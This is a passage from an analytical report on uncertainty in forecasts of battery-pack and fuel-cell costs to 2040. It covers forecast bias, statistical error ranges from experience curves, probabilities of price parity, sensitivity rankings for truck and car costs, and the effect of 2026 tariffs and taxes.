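After earlier downward revisions, the 2023 forecast was higher than the one before it. It looks neither cautious nor bold compared with Wright's law, which would bring the average pack from $117 to about $86 per kWh by 2030, assuming 1.4 more doublings of cumulative production and a 20% learning rate.

Old data should cause smaller errors from now on, because prices are falling more slowly. If prices fall 4% a year, a five-year-old price is 23% too high, whereas at earlier rates of decline it was more than double the current price. Forecasters who know about the bias can also correct for it, as the Indian study did by using auction prices, though they could overcorrect. However, many energy studies still assume storage costs for 2030 that are higher than current market prices, and new studies will probably copy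 those assumptions for years. A cheaper chemistry that no current forecast includes would also make today's forecasts too high.

It therefore seems better to correct the causes of the bias than to reduce every forecast by a standard percentage. An analyst can replace an old starting price, check the demand forecast and allow for a change of chemistry. Dividing BloombergNEF's $87 by 1.4, roughly the error in Nykvist and Nilsson's forecast, would instead give $62 in 2030, which requires prices to fall by 15% a year. Doing the same to the $60 assumed for the worked car in 2040 would give $43 and make the car about $1,600 cheaper at retail. A battery price of $43 is possible, but it belongs in a low-cost case because recent specialist forecasts offer no good evidence that $60 is too high.

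## Putting a probability range on a 2040 cost

Burke and colleagues use low, base and high battery prices of $65, $70 and $75 per kWh for 2040. If battery forecasts are about as inaccurate as past forecasts for other technologies, the chance that the actual price falls between $65 and $75 is only about 9%, calculated by the method explained below.

Low and high cases come without probabilities, and the way analysts build them makes their likelihood hard to guess. A high case often combines an unfavourable value for every input. If three inputs each have a 10% chance of being worse than assumed, the chance that all three are worse is 0.1% if they are independent, but it could be nearly 10% if the same cause drives them all.

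The alternative is to measure how wrong a simple forecasting rule has been in the past and assume it will be about as wrong in the future.

### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed such a method from the general form of Moore's law. They model the natural logarithm of cost, y, as

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. In natural logarithms, a change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10%. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility.

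This is a random walk with a trend. The forecast starts from the latest price and applies the average change from there, so the effect of a shock persists. The 5% rise in battery prices in 2026 would therefore raise the forecast for every later year by 5%, apart from its small effect on the average change. A line fitted through past prices would instead imply that an unusually high price will soon return to the line.

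The average annual price change depends only on the first and last prices, because the prices in between cancel out. The result is therefore sensitive to the period chosen. BloombergNEF's average pack price fell by about 15% a year between 2010 and 2026, but by only 7% a year over the last five years. Extending those rates to 2040 gives $13 and $45 per kWh, respectively.

### The error formula

In the simple case, where each year's shock is independent of the last, the variance of the forecast error is

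K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, is there because shocks accumulate, and it would remain even if the analyst knew the trend exactly. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the trend. It grows with the square of the horizon because an error of 1% a year in the trend adds up to about 14% after 14 years. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back.

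As an illustration, take a volatility of 10%, 15 past changes and a 14-year horizon, from 2026 to 2040:

- The bracket is 14 + 196/15 = 27.1.
- The standard error is 0.10 × √27.1 = 0.52 in logarithms.
- A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 1.02.
- Converting back from logarithms, e to the power 1.02 is 2.8.

The price should therefore fall between the central figure divided by 2.8 and the central figure multiplied by 2.8. For a central price of $60 per kWh, that is $22 to $166. The same inputs give a factor of 1.7 after five years and 2.2 after ten.

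In dollars, the range extends further above the central figure than below it, and the central figure is a median rather than a mean. With a standard error of 0.52, the mean is about 14% higher, or $69. A fleet operator who budgets for many purchases at the median price would, on average, set aside too little.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with hindcasts, using cost records for technologies including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. Starting from a past year, they estimated the trend and volatility from only the five latest yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. They then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

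Dividing each error by the technology's estimated volatility allows volatile and stable technologies to be compared. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, and shrank as expected when the forecasts used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes.

The simple formula was too confident, though. It predicted only about half the average squared error. Good and bad years tend to cluster, so shocks cancel out less than the formula assumes. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. A carry-over of 0.63 matched the errors well across the whole range of horizons. For long records and horizons, the correction multiplies the variance by approximately

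(1 + ρ)² / (1 + ρ²)

where ρ is the carry-over. At 0.63 the variance nearly doubles, and the illustrative range widens from a factor of 2.8 to 4.1.

The size of the carry-over is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond measured an average of only about 0.25 in the individual records, but ranges based on 0.63 fit the errors better. They chose 0.63 to match the same errors they used to judge the method, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice. It is still impressive that one value worked for so many horizons.

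In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted. Few records are long enough to test this properly, but it is a reason not to assume that 14-year statistical forecasts err only by underestimating the fall in costs.

### How little Wright's law added

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise with Wright's law, using 51 of the same technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric cookers, whose production hadn't grown. Their model relates each year's change in log cost to that year's growth in cumulative production.

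Forecasts using Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than those using Moore's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The comparison favoured Wright's law, because the researchers used actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

The test can't show which law to trust for 2040. The laws give nearly the same forecast while cumulative production grows steadily, as it did for most of these technologies, but battery growth is about to slow. A $104 pack would cost about $15 in 2040 under Moore's law and about $50 under Wright's law, and neither law's error formula includes the possibility that the other law is right.

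### A range for battery packs

BloombergNEF's average pack price changed by +7%, −14%, −20%, −8% and +5% in the five years to 2026, after inflation. Measured in logarithms, those changes have a standard deviation of 12.6%.

Five changes are too few to establish volatility, but we can check the estimate against other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have more volatile costs. Their fitted line puts volatility at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline, both in logarithms. For the 13% yearly fall that Ziegler and Trancik found in lithium-ion cells, the line also gives a volatility of 12.6%. The match is this close by luck, but it suggests that the estimate is about right.

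For Wright's law, the second term of the error formula changes. If production growth is steady within each period, the variance becomes

K² × [τ + (τ²/m) × (g₁/g₀)²]

where g₀ is the past yearly growth of cumulative production and g₁ is its future growth, both in logarithms. Slower growth means fewer doublings, so an error in the learning rate does less damage.

Cumulative battery production grew about twelvefold between 2018 and 2026, a growth rate of 0.31 a year in natural logs. Three more doublings by 2040 would mean slower growth, at 0.15 a year. Pack prices since 2018 imply a learning rate of about 17%, so those three doublings would lower the average vehicle pack price from $104 to $60 per kWh. The table gives different ranges around the $60 figure. Its last row uses a carry-over of 0.19, the average Lafond and colleagues measured in their data.

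| Inputs for a 14-year forecast | Standard error in logs | 95% range, times each way | Range around $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: 10% volatility, 15 past changes | 0.52 | 2.8 | $22–166 |
| Battery volatility, 8 past changes, Moore's law | 0.78 | 4.6 | $13–277 |
| Battery volatility, 8 past changes, Wright's law | 0.56 | 3.0 | $20–179 |
| The same, with shocks that carry over | 0.65 | 3.6 | $17–215 |

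The last row is the best of these estimates because the hindcasts clearly showed clustered shocks. It gives a 50% range of $39 to $93 and an 80% range of $26 to $138. With the higher carry-over of 0.63, the 95% range would be a factor of 4.5 in each direction.

More data would narrow the range only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. Our World in Data's series of cell prices runs from 1991 to 2024, which gives 33 yearly changes. A record that long would cut the factor from 3.6 to about 3.1, and even perfect knowledge of the learning rate would cut it only to 2.9.

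All these figures are calculated as if the volatility were known. When the volatility is estimated from a short record, Farmer and Lafond use the Student distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. With five changes, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the range widens to a factor of six each way. This seems too cautious for batteries, since evidence from other technologies supports the same volatility.

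### From a range to the chance of price parity

A distribution can answer questions that a low and a high case can't. Farmer and Lafond use theirs to estimate the chance that solar panels will undercut a hypothetical rival by a given year. The same calculation works for a fixed threshold:

chance of being below the threshold = Φ[ln(threshold / median) / standard error]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, available in any spreadsheet.

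The electric car in the worked example matches the petrol car's price in 2040 if its 64 kWh battery costs $69 per kWh. With a median of $60 and a standard error of 0.65, the chance that batteries cost $69 or less is a little under 60%. With a 77 kWh battery, the car needs a cost of $57 per kWh, and the chance falls to 47%. The chance of meeting Burke and colleagues' threshold of $84 is 70%.

A single forecast of $60 would suggest parity in the first and third cases but not in the second, although the probabilities in the first two are both close to 50%. These probabilities account only for uncertainty in the battery price. Including uncertainty about the motor, the mark-up or the petrol car would move them closer to 50%.

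The same distribution gives a 20% chance that packs will cost more in 2040 than they do now, after inflation. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated in 2015 about a 5% chance that prices would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Solar panel prices were slightly more volatile than battery prices, but the solar forecast drew on 33 past changes and assumed that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year. The battery forecast assumes that the decline will slow to about 4% a year, so shocks can more easily cancel it.

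### Way and colleagues' battery forecast

Way and colleagues (2022) applied the Wright's law version to batteries, solar panels, wind turbines and electrolysers. They fitted it to past prices, with the same carry-over of 0.19, and simulated many possible futures. Each simulation draws a learning rate from the range the data allow, then a random shock for every year, and calculates the price year by year. The simulated prices together form the forecast distribution.

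Way and colleagues' battery forecast depends on how many batteries the world builds. In their fast scenario, where fossil fuels largely disappear by about 2050, battery prices at first keep falling at their historical rate of about 10% a year, then fall more slowly as production growth tapers off. The median price stays higher in scenarios with slower growth. But even in a scenario where fossil fuels remain dominant, it is well below the projections they collected from the IEA and large energy models.

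They also ran hindcasts for batteries from several past dates, using actual production for the forecast years, as Lafond and colleagues did. Most later prices fell inside the 95% ranges.

A simplified version of Way and colleagues' forecast can be compared with prices since 2020. It starts from the 2020 average pack price, about $174 in 2026 dollars, and uses Ziegler and Trancik's 20% learning rate and 24 years of data, 12.6% volatility, and the earlier production estimates. Way and colleagues based their forecast on consumer cells, but they note that vehicle pack costs had converged with cell costs by then.

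| Year | Median forecast, 2026 dollars per kWh | 95% range | Actual average pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 142 | 93–217 | 174 |
| 2024 | 114 | 61–212 | 120 |
| 2026 | 93 | 42–206 | 117 |

Every actual price is inside its range but above the median. The 2026 price is also inside the 50% range of $71 to $122. This supports the method only mildly, because prices are unlikely to fall outside ranges this wide and the three results aren't independent. A spike like the one in 2022 affects several years at once.

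### What the ranges leave out

The ranges for Wright's law assume that future production is known. If the number of doublings by 2040 is uncertain by half a doubling either way, the 95% range for batteries grows by only about 1%. Uncertainty about production matters far more for fuel cells. Burke and colleagues' low- and high-cost cases assume yearly output in 2040 that differs by a factor of ten. If cumulative output also differed tenfold, then at an 18% learning rate the cost would be nearly twice as high in the case with less production.

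Successful technologies are probably over-represented in the tests. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. They chose these using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably have a strong sample bias, because they come from published learning curves rather than a representative sample. This bias is a small problem for batteries, whose prices have fallen for over three decades, but a larger one for vehicle fuel cells, which could still turn out to be one of the technologies that don't improve.

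Trends can also change permanently. The hindcasts include some technologies whose trends broke, so the ranges allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency, but not for a break specific to batteries. According to IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026), Stoikou of BloombergNEF sees the 2026 price rise as a sign that the industry is maturing and thinks vehicle batteries are becoming more predictable. Stoikou considers storage still more volatile because demand depends on individual projects. If Stoikou is right, volatility estimated from all packs is too high for vehicle packs. But one calm year for vehicle packs is weak evidence, and prices could also fall more slowly as the industry matures.

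Some analysts expect the opposite kind of break. Way and colleagues mention evidence that technologies may keep improving at the same rate after their growth slows. Battery prices would then follow Moore's law, and the $60 median would be much too high.

There is too little data on fuel-cell costs to use these methods. DOE's modelled cost of a truck fuel-cell system fell from $198 to $155 per kW in three yearly steps, which gives a volatility of 2.7%. With that volatility, the simple formula gives a 95% range for 2040 of a factor of 1.7 each way. The volatility is misleading because it measures how much the modellers revised their estimate each year, not how uncertain manufacturers' future prices are. With the volatility typical of a technology that improves by 8% a year, the formula gives a range of a factor of five each way.

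Way and colleagues had a similar problem with PEM electrolysers, whose price record was short and volatile. Their hindcasts were less accurate than for batteries, and their ranges were wide enough to reflect this. A fuel-cell projection should either have a range at least as wide or present separate results for different production volumes without attaching probabilities to them.

### Floors and engineering judgement

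The lower end of the statistical range is the most obvious target for objection. At $17 per kWh, a complete pack would cost barely more than the cathode material in an LFP cell does now. The formula doesn't account for material costs. It keeps prices above zero, but otherwise makes a fall from $34 to $17 as likely as one from $340 to $170.

Way and colleagues reply that they know of no empirical evidence for cost floors, and they don't use them. For their main example, solar power, they examined 2,905 projections of how fast system costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. They think floors and limits on deployment are a likely cause of such errors, because both always raise projected costs.

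This is a strong argument against floors that modellers choose without a clear physical basis. It is weaker against a floor based only on the cost of the minerals in a specified cell, although manufacturers can avoid even that floor by changing the chemistry. The dispute matters more for higher floors. In the distribution above, the chance of a price below $15 is about 2%, so a floor there changes almost nothing. The chance is 14% for a floor of $30 and 33% for one of $45. Raising every lower price to any of these floors would leave the $60 median unchanged, but a high floor could make the low-cost case look impossible when it isn't.

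Engineering judgement is more useful at the upper end of the range. A 20% chance of packs costing more than $104 in 2040 looks high when Chinese buyers already pay $88 on average and manufacturers know how to build the cheaper packs. A statistical model takes neither fact into account. But knowing how to make cheap packs doesn't guarantee low prices, as the rise in North American prices in 2026 showed.

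Experts also have a poor record of setting ranges, as Meng and colleagues showed by comparing expert judgement with statistical models. Farmer and Lafond point out that for decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. They still recommend using expert opinion alongside statistics.

For batteries, analysts can reasonably use engineering to set the starting price, the chemistry and any price floor, and past forecast errors to set the width of the range. An analyst who then narrows the range should state what rules out the excluded prices. For example, others can check the claim that packs won't cost $150 because Chinese factories can supply them for less, and that reason no longer applies if a tariff keeps those packs out.

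## Finding which uncertainties matter most

The 95% range for battery pack costs in 2040 is $17 to $215 per kWh. Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find which input to work on, because the width of the range doesn't show this. They change the inputs and compare how far the result moves. Different ways of doing this can rank the same inputs differently.

### One input at a time

The simplest method changes one input and holds the others at their central values. With a starting price of $104 per kWh, a 20% learning rate and three doublings of cumulative production, a battery pack costs $53 in 2040. Changing each input separately gives:

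| Input | Range tested | Pack price in 2040, $ per kWh | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 14% to 30% | 66 to 36 | 30 |
| Starting price | $88 to $145 | 45 to 74 | 29 |
| Doublings | 2 to 4 | 67 to 43 | 24 |

The starting prices are the 2026 averages for all packs in China and North America, so region can matter as much as the learning rate. In a projection for one country, the uncertainty is how much of its price gap with China will close by 2040.

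The ranking depends on the range assumed for each input. If the analyst were confident that the learning rate was between 18% and 22%, varying it would change the price by only $8, and it would rank last.

Some studies avoid choosing ranges by changing every input by the same percentage. *Systemic Decarbonization of Road Freight Transport* raises each input to its truck cost model by 10%. A 10% higher battery price raises the ownership cost of a long-range battery truck by 2.2%, while a 10% higher fuel-cell price raises the ownership cost of a fuel-cell truck by 1.1%. The battery price seems to matter twice as much, but it is easier to predict. If the actual battery price could be 30% higher than assumed and the fuel-cell price 100% higher, ownership costs would rise by about 7% and 11%, and the fuel-cell price would matter more.

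### Several inputs together

Changing the inputs together shows how low or high the projected price could go, though both extremes are unlikely. A Chinese starting price, a 30% learning rate and four doublings give $21 per kWh, while a North American starting price, a 14% learning rate and two doublings give $107 per kWh.

Combining inputs also reveals interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In Hoppe and colleagues' optimistic case for European trucks in 2030, battery trucks cost less to own than diesels for 96% to almost 100% of kilometres driven, and removing the EU's support policies lowers this only to 88–98%. In their medium case, removing the same policies cuts the share for large-battery trucks from 69% to less than 10%. Testing the policies only in the optimistic case would therefore make them seem unimportant.

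In the pessimistic case, battery trucks are expensive and diesel trucks become cheaper and more efficient. Small-battery trucks then win on cost for only 14% of kilometres, and large-battery trucks for 3%. Fuel-cell trucks win for 78% of kilometres in the optimistic case and for essentially none in the other two.

### Shares of variance

A Monte Carlo analysis draws a value for every input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then work out how much of the variation comes from each input. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index:

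Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result and Xᵢ is one input. The numerator measures how much the average result varies as Xᵢ changes, with each average taken over all the other inputs. A total Sobol index also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) explains that the total indices can add up to more than 100% when the effects aren't purely additive.

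If every value in the ranges above is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the learning rate accounts for 42% of the variance in the 2040 pack price, the starting price for 29%, and the number of doublings for 27%. Interactions account for less than 2%, so varying one input at a time gives nearly the same ranking here with much less work.

*Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) compared methods on a molten carbonate fuel cell, with a similar outcome. One-at-a-time testing took 10 model runs and Monte Carlo took 10,000. The uncertainty estimate from one-at-a-time testing was about 5% lower, but the methods ranked the inputs similarly.

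An input's share of the variance depends on the ranges the analyst chose, and it applies to only one result. In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations*, the cost of onshore wind affects a power system's total cost the most, but the cost of hydrogen storage has the most influence on how much grid the system needs. A vehicle study likewise needs to rank its inputs separately for purchase price and ownership cost.

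Variance studies of trucks also identify influential inputs that cost projections often hold fixed. One Sobol analysis of a heavy battery truck found that the combined weight of truck and load explained 25% to 77% of the variance in energy use, depending on the route.

### Testing the UC Davis conclusions

Burke and colleagues at UC Davis change one input at a time, using low and high values that they call "almost equally plausible" as their base values. For the delivery truck in 2030, the five-year ownership costs are:

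| Input | Truck | Low, cents per mile | Base | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel, $2.81–4.69 per gallon | Diesel | 76 | 83 | 89 |
| Electricity, $0.12–0.27 per kWh | Battery-electric | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Battery, $75–125 per kWh | Battery-electric | 66 | 73 | 78 |
| Hydrogen, $6–9 per kg | Fuel-cell | 74 | 77 | 84 |
| Fuel cell, $90–145 per kW | Fuel-cell | 75 | 77 | 80 |

For 2025, hydrogen has the largest effect, moving the fuel-cell truck's cost from 92 to 109 cents.

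Burke and colleagues conclude that reasonable changes to the inputs don't greatly alter how the trucks compare. This holds for the battery delivery truck when only one input changes, because no single change makes it more expensive than the diesel. But combining any two of the three unfavourable values does. With expensive electricity and cheap diesel, for example, the battery truck costs 80 cents a mile and the diesel 76. The fuel-cell truck becomes a cent more expensive than the diesel after just one change, either cheap diesel or expensive hydrogen.

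The published tables contain enough information for a fuller test. Electricity, batteries and diesel each have three values, which makes 27 combinations. The last column below shows how often the battery truck is cheaper than the diesel:

| Vehicle in 2030 | Base difference from diesel, cents per mile | One input changed | All inputs changed | Battery version cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City bus | −40 | −55 to −24 | −68 to −3 | 27 of 27 |
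| Delivery truck | −10 | −17 to −3 | −26 to +9 | 23 of 27 |
| Heavy-duty pickup | −5 | −10 to 0 | −15 to +8 | 20 of 27 |
| Short-haul tractor | +6 | −4 to +25 | −19 to +41 | 7 of 27 |
| Long-haul tractor, 500 miles | +10 | −1 to +26 | −18 to +43 | 6 of 27 |

If the three values are about equally likely and the inputs are independent, the delivery truck has an 85% chance of beating diesel. The bus beats diesel in every combination, so the study's conclusion is very robust for the bus. It is much weaker for the tractors, where a high diesel price alone reverses the result.

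The same test gives the fuel-cell delivery truck a 70% chance of beating diesel and the short-haul fuel-cell tractor no chance. It can't cover the long-haul fuel-cell truck, because the study's sensitivity table lists the truck's base cost as 75 cents a mile, below the 81 cents with a cheap fuel cell. The main results put the base cost at 82 cents.

A bigger problem is that the ranges are too narrow. The high fuel-cell price of $145 per kW is below the $155 that DOE's model gives for a factory making 50,000 systems a year. The high electricity price is 27 cents, compared with NREL's estimate of 36 cents for public charging in 2025. The high hydrogen price is $9 per kg, compared with the American estimate of $15.25 that Hoppe and colleagues cite. The high battery price is about $158 per kWh in 2026 dollars, but truck makers outside China still pay $207. If they still paid $207 in 2030, the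 battery delivery truck would cost about 13 cents a mile more than in the base case, which alone would make it more expensive than the diesel truck.

### Tariffs and taxes in 2026

None of these tests includes trade policy, which helped to raise North American battery prices by 16% in 2026. American duties on Chinese batteries have been especially hard to predict. Energy-Storage.news' *US increases tariffs on batteries from China to 25%* reported that the battery duty rose from 7.5% to 25%. The US then added general tariffs. Energy-Storage.news' *Trump announces additional 10% tariff on China* calculated that the combined rate from January 2026 would be 48.4%, and after a further announcement, *Trump's 1930s-level tariffs bring China battery duty to 82%* put the figure at 82%.

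A battery pack priced at $88 per kWh before duty costs $110 per kWh with a 25% duty, $131 with a 48.4% duty and $160 with an 82% duty. The $50 difference between the lowest and highest duties is larger than the change caused by any input in the 2040 example.

The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's global tariffs on 20 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Chinese Climate Tech Wins From US Supreme Court Tariff Ruling* (2026) warned that the relief could be short-lived, and in July the government used a different law to impose tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. In November it proposed a 20% tariff on China that could begin in January 2027. According to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026), importers who also face certain existing tariffs would pay only the higher rate, so adding up all the announced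 rates would overstate the cost.

Tariffs pushed US imports of Chinese batteries to their lowest level since 2021, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *US battery imports fall to five-year low*. Local production avoids the duty but costs more, so a tariff can keep prices high even when few buyers pay it.

China's own tax changes have a smaller effect. Losing the full 9% export rebate adds roughly $8 to an $88 pack. Bloomberg's *China to Cut Export Tax Rebates to Ease Global Trade Tensions* (2026) describes the cut as an attempt to reassure trading partners worried about surging Chinese exports.

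The new consumption tax mainly affects buyers inside China. China's Ministry of Finance and State Taxation Administration announced the end of the rebate in *关于调整光伏等产品出口退税政策的公告* (2026), but kept the rule that refunds or waives consumption tax on exports. At its full rate of 4%, the tax would add about $3.50 to an $88 pack. An analyst should therefore add only the lost rebate to the price of an exported battery, and only the consumption tax to the price of one sold in China.

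China's government wants the consumption tax to curb overcapacity, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s finance ministry announces end to domestic lithium ion tax exemption*. Battery-News' *China to End Tax Exemption for Lithium-Ion Batteries* reports that sodium-ion batteries, solid-state batteries and fuel cells stay exempt until the end of 2028. The exemption won't make sodium-ion much more competitive on price yet. According to Joule Post, Chinese sodium-ion cells are priced at $80 per kWh and LFP cells at $58, so a 4% tax on LFP cells closes only about a tenth of the gap.

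### Do the shocks fade?

Stoikou told Kothari that such shocks rarely matter over five or ten years. That may be true of the world average but misleading for one country. A constant 25% tariff makes the battery 25% more expensive in every year it applies, even though prices keep falling at the same yearly rate. If North America keeps its full percentage premium over China until 2040, its packs cost $74 per kWh in the example instead of $45. For a car with a 64 kWh pack, that adds about $2,800 to the retail price at DOE's mark-up.

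American tariffs on Chinese batteries date from 2018 and have lasted through three presidential terms. In October 2026 the US trade office confirmed that its tariffs on China would continue during a second four-year review, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Keeps 100% Tariff on Covered EVs From China During Trade Review* (2026). Domestic industry had asked the office to keep the tariffs. Companies that build factories protected by a tariff have a reason to defend it, which makes it less likely to be removed.

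Cost gaps between regions can also narrow, as the one between Europe and China did in 2026. New American factories should become more efficient with practice, but how fast depends partly on whether manufacturing knowledge crosses borders. Atouife and Jenkins argue that this knowledge spreads through joint ventures, technology licences, equipment suppliers and engineers who change employers. Policies that restrict these channels could preserve the cost gaps even after a tariff ends.

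For North America in 2040, assuming that half the gap closes seems reasonable. That gives about $60 per kWh, with $45 and $74 as alternatives to test. Today's exact tariff rate is a poor guide because it has changed so often, but assuming no barrier would ignore eight years of experience.

### Inputs that move together

The calculations so far treat the inputs as independent, but many share a cause. When two effects, A and B, add up, the variance of their sum is

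Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where σ is each effect's standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between them. A positive correlation widens the result, and a negative one narrows it.

The range of projected costs depends on how learning and demand growth are related. Starting from $104 per kWh, a 30% learning rate with four doublings gives $25, and a 14% rate with two doublings gives $77. Those would be the two ends of the range if fast learning always came with fast growth. If fast learning always came with slow growth, the range would be only $51 to $57.

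The learning rate and future production are probably positively correlated, because cheaper batteries sell better. But the way analysts measure production can create a negative correlation. Counting only vehicle batteries, as Nykvist and Nilsson did, gives a lower learning rate but more doublings still to come. These two errors partly cancel if the learning rate and the production forecast use the same definition of production, but they may not if the rate and forecast come from different sources.

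Higher metal prices can also offset the savings from growing demand. A fourth doubling would lower the pack price in the example from $53 to $43, but a metal price spike could add $10 or more. Something like this happened in 2026, when BloombergNEF expected energy storage deployments to grow by 45%, as Colthorpe reported, and rack prices jumped.

The link varies, though. In 2025 battery metals also became more expensive, but pack prices fell by 8%, which BloombergNEF attributed to overcapacity, competition and the shift to LFP. Manufacturers seem to pass metal costs on to buyers more easily when factories are busy. The offset should also be weaker in 2040 than next year, because mining companies will have had time to respond to higher demand.

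Electricity and hydrogen prices matter most for comparisons between battery and fuel-cell trucks. Hoppe and colleagues find that fuel-cell trucks beat battery trucks in only one scenario, which combines expensive electricity and slow battery progress with cheap fuel cells and very cheap hydrogen. Their hydrogen comes from electrolysis, so expensive electricity would normally make hydrogen expensive too. Energy costs would then rise more for the fuel-cell truck, because it uses 227 kWh of hydrogen per 100 km while the battery truck uses 110 kWh of electricity, and electrolysis wastes some energy as well. The scenario is possible if ships bring hydrogen from places with cheap power, but the link between the two prices makes it less likely.

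### Ranking by purchase price

The table shows how much each input changes a vehicle's purchase price in 2040. The estimates for the battery car use the earlier $104 example for the first three inputs and $60 per kWh for the other two. Those for the tractor start from the $207 that truck makers outside China pay today.

| Vehicle | Input and range | Effect on purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| Battery car, 64 kWh | Learning rate, 14–30% | $2,900 |
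| | Starting price, $88–145 per kWh | $2,800 |
| | Doublings, 2–4 | $2,300 |
| | Mark-up on the battery, 5–50% | $1,700 |
| | Pack size, 64–77 kWh | $1,200 |
| Short-haul battery tractor, 473 kWh | Learning rate, 14–30% | $31,600 |
| | Starting price, $107–207 per kWh | $26,600 |
| | Doublings, 2–4 | $24,800 |
| | Oversizing the pack by 0–50% | $18,400 |
| | Integration factor, 1.1–1.4 | $15,000 |
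| Fuel-cell car, 98 kW | Fuel-cell design and factory scale | $10,500 |
| | Technical progress, 2–8% a year | $6,500 |
| | Tank, $585–800 per kg | $1,500 |

For the battery car, the top three inputs have effects on cost too similar for their order to mean much. Range affects the cost more than any of them, since a 400-mile version costs about $5,100 more than a 200-mile one. But range is a choice rather than an uncertainty, so the analyst can remove its effect by stating the range assumed.

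The same three inputs matter most for the tractor. In the United States, however, battery and integration costs do not clearly explain about $100,000 of the premium that buyers currently pay for an electric tractor. Whether that premium lasts probably matters more than everything in the table.

The main uncertainty for the fuel-cell car is whether anyone will mass-produce fuel-cell systems. The $10,500 is the difference in system cost between a factory making 100,000 of DOE's modelled systems a year and one making 3,000 systems like those in the 2017 Toyota Mirai, assuming the same yearly progress for both. In a long-haul truck, the cost of the tank is a larger uncertainty than in a car because the tank has to hold over ten times as much hydrogen.

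### Ranking by ownership cost

Energy prices matter much more for ownership cost. For trucks, the UC Davis results can also give shares of variance in the cost difference from diesel in 2030, again treating each low, base and high value as equally likely:

| Vehicle | Diesel price | Electricity or hydrogen price | Battery or fuel-cell price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery delivery truck | 40% | 25% | 35% |
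| Short-haul battery tractor | 27% | 61% | 13% |
| Long-haul battery tractor, 500 miles | 34% | 49% | 17% |
| Fuel-cell delivery truck | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| Short-haul fuel-cell tractor | 35% | 62% | 2% |

The more a truck drives, the more the price of its energy matters compared with the price of its components. A better forecast of battery costs would therefore help a delivery company more than a haulage firm, which should put more effort into finding out what it will pay for charging.

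Burke and colleagues don't vary distance driven in these tests, so it is missing from this ranking, but it probably belongs near the top. In *Systemic Decarbonization of Road Freight Transport*, driving 10% farther cuts a fuel-cell truck's cost by 5.2%, several times the effect of a 10% change in fuel-cell price.

For a battery car, the largest uncertainty in ownership cost is often where the driver charges. Charging the 2040 car at public stations for 36 cents per kWh would cost about $500 a year more than charging it at home for 17 cents. After about six years, the extra cost adds up to more than the whole effect of the learning rate on the purchase price. The petrol price comes next, since a change of $1 a gallon shifts the annual cost difference between the car and a petrol model by about $340.

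For a fuel-cell car, the price of hydrogen is by far the most important uncertainty. Each extra dollar per kg adds about $190 a year to the driver's fuel bill at the efficiency of DOE's current design. A driver paying $15 per kg instead of $5 would spend an extra $10,500 in less than six years, which is as much as the car's price varies with fuel-cell design and factory scale.
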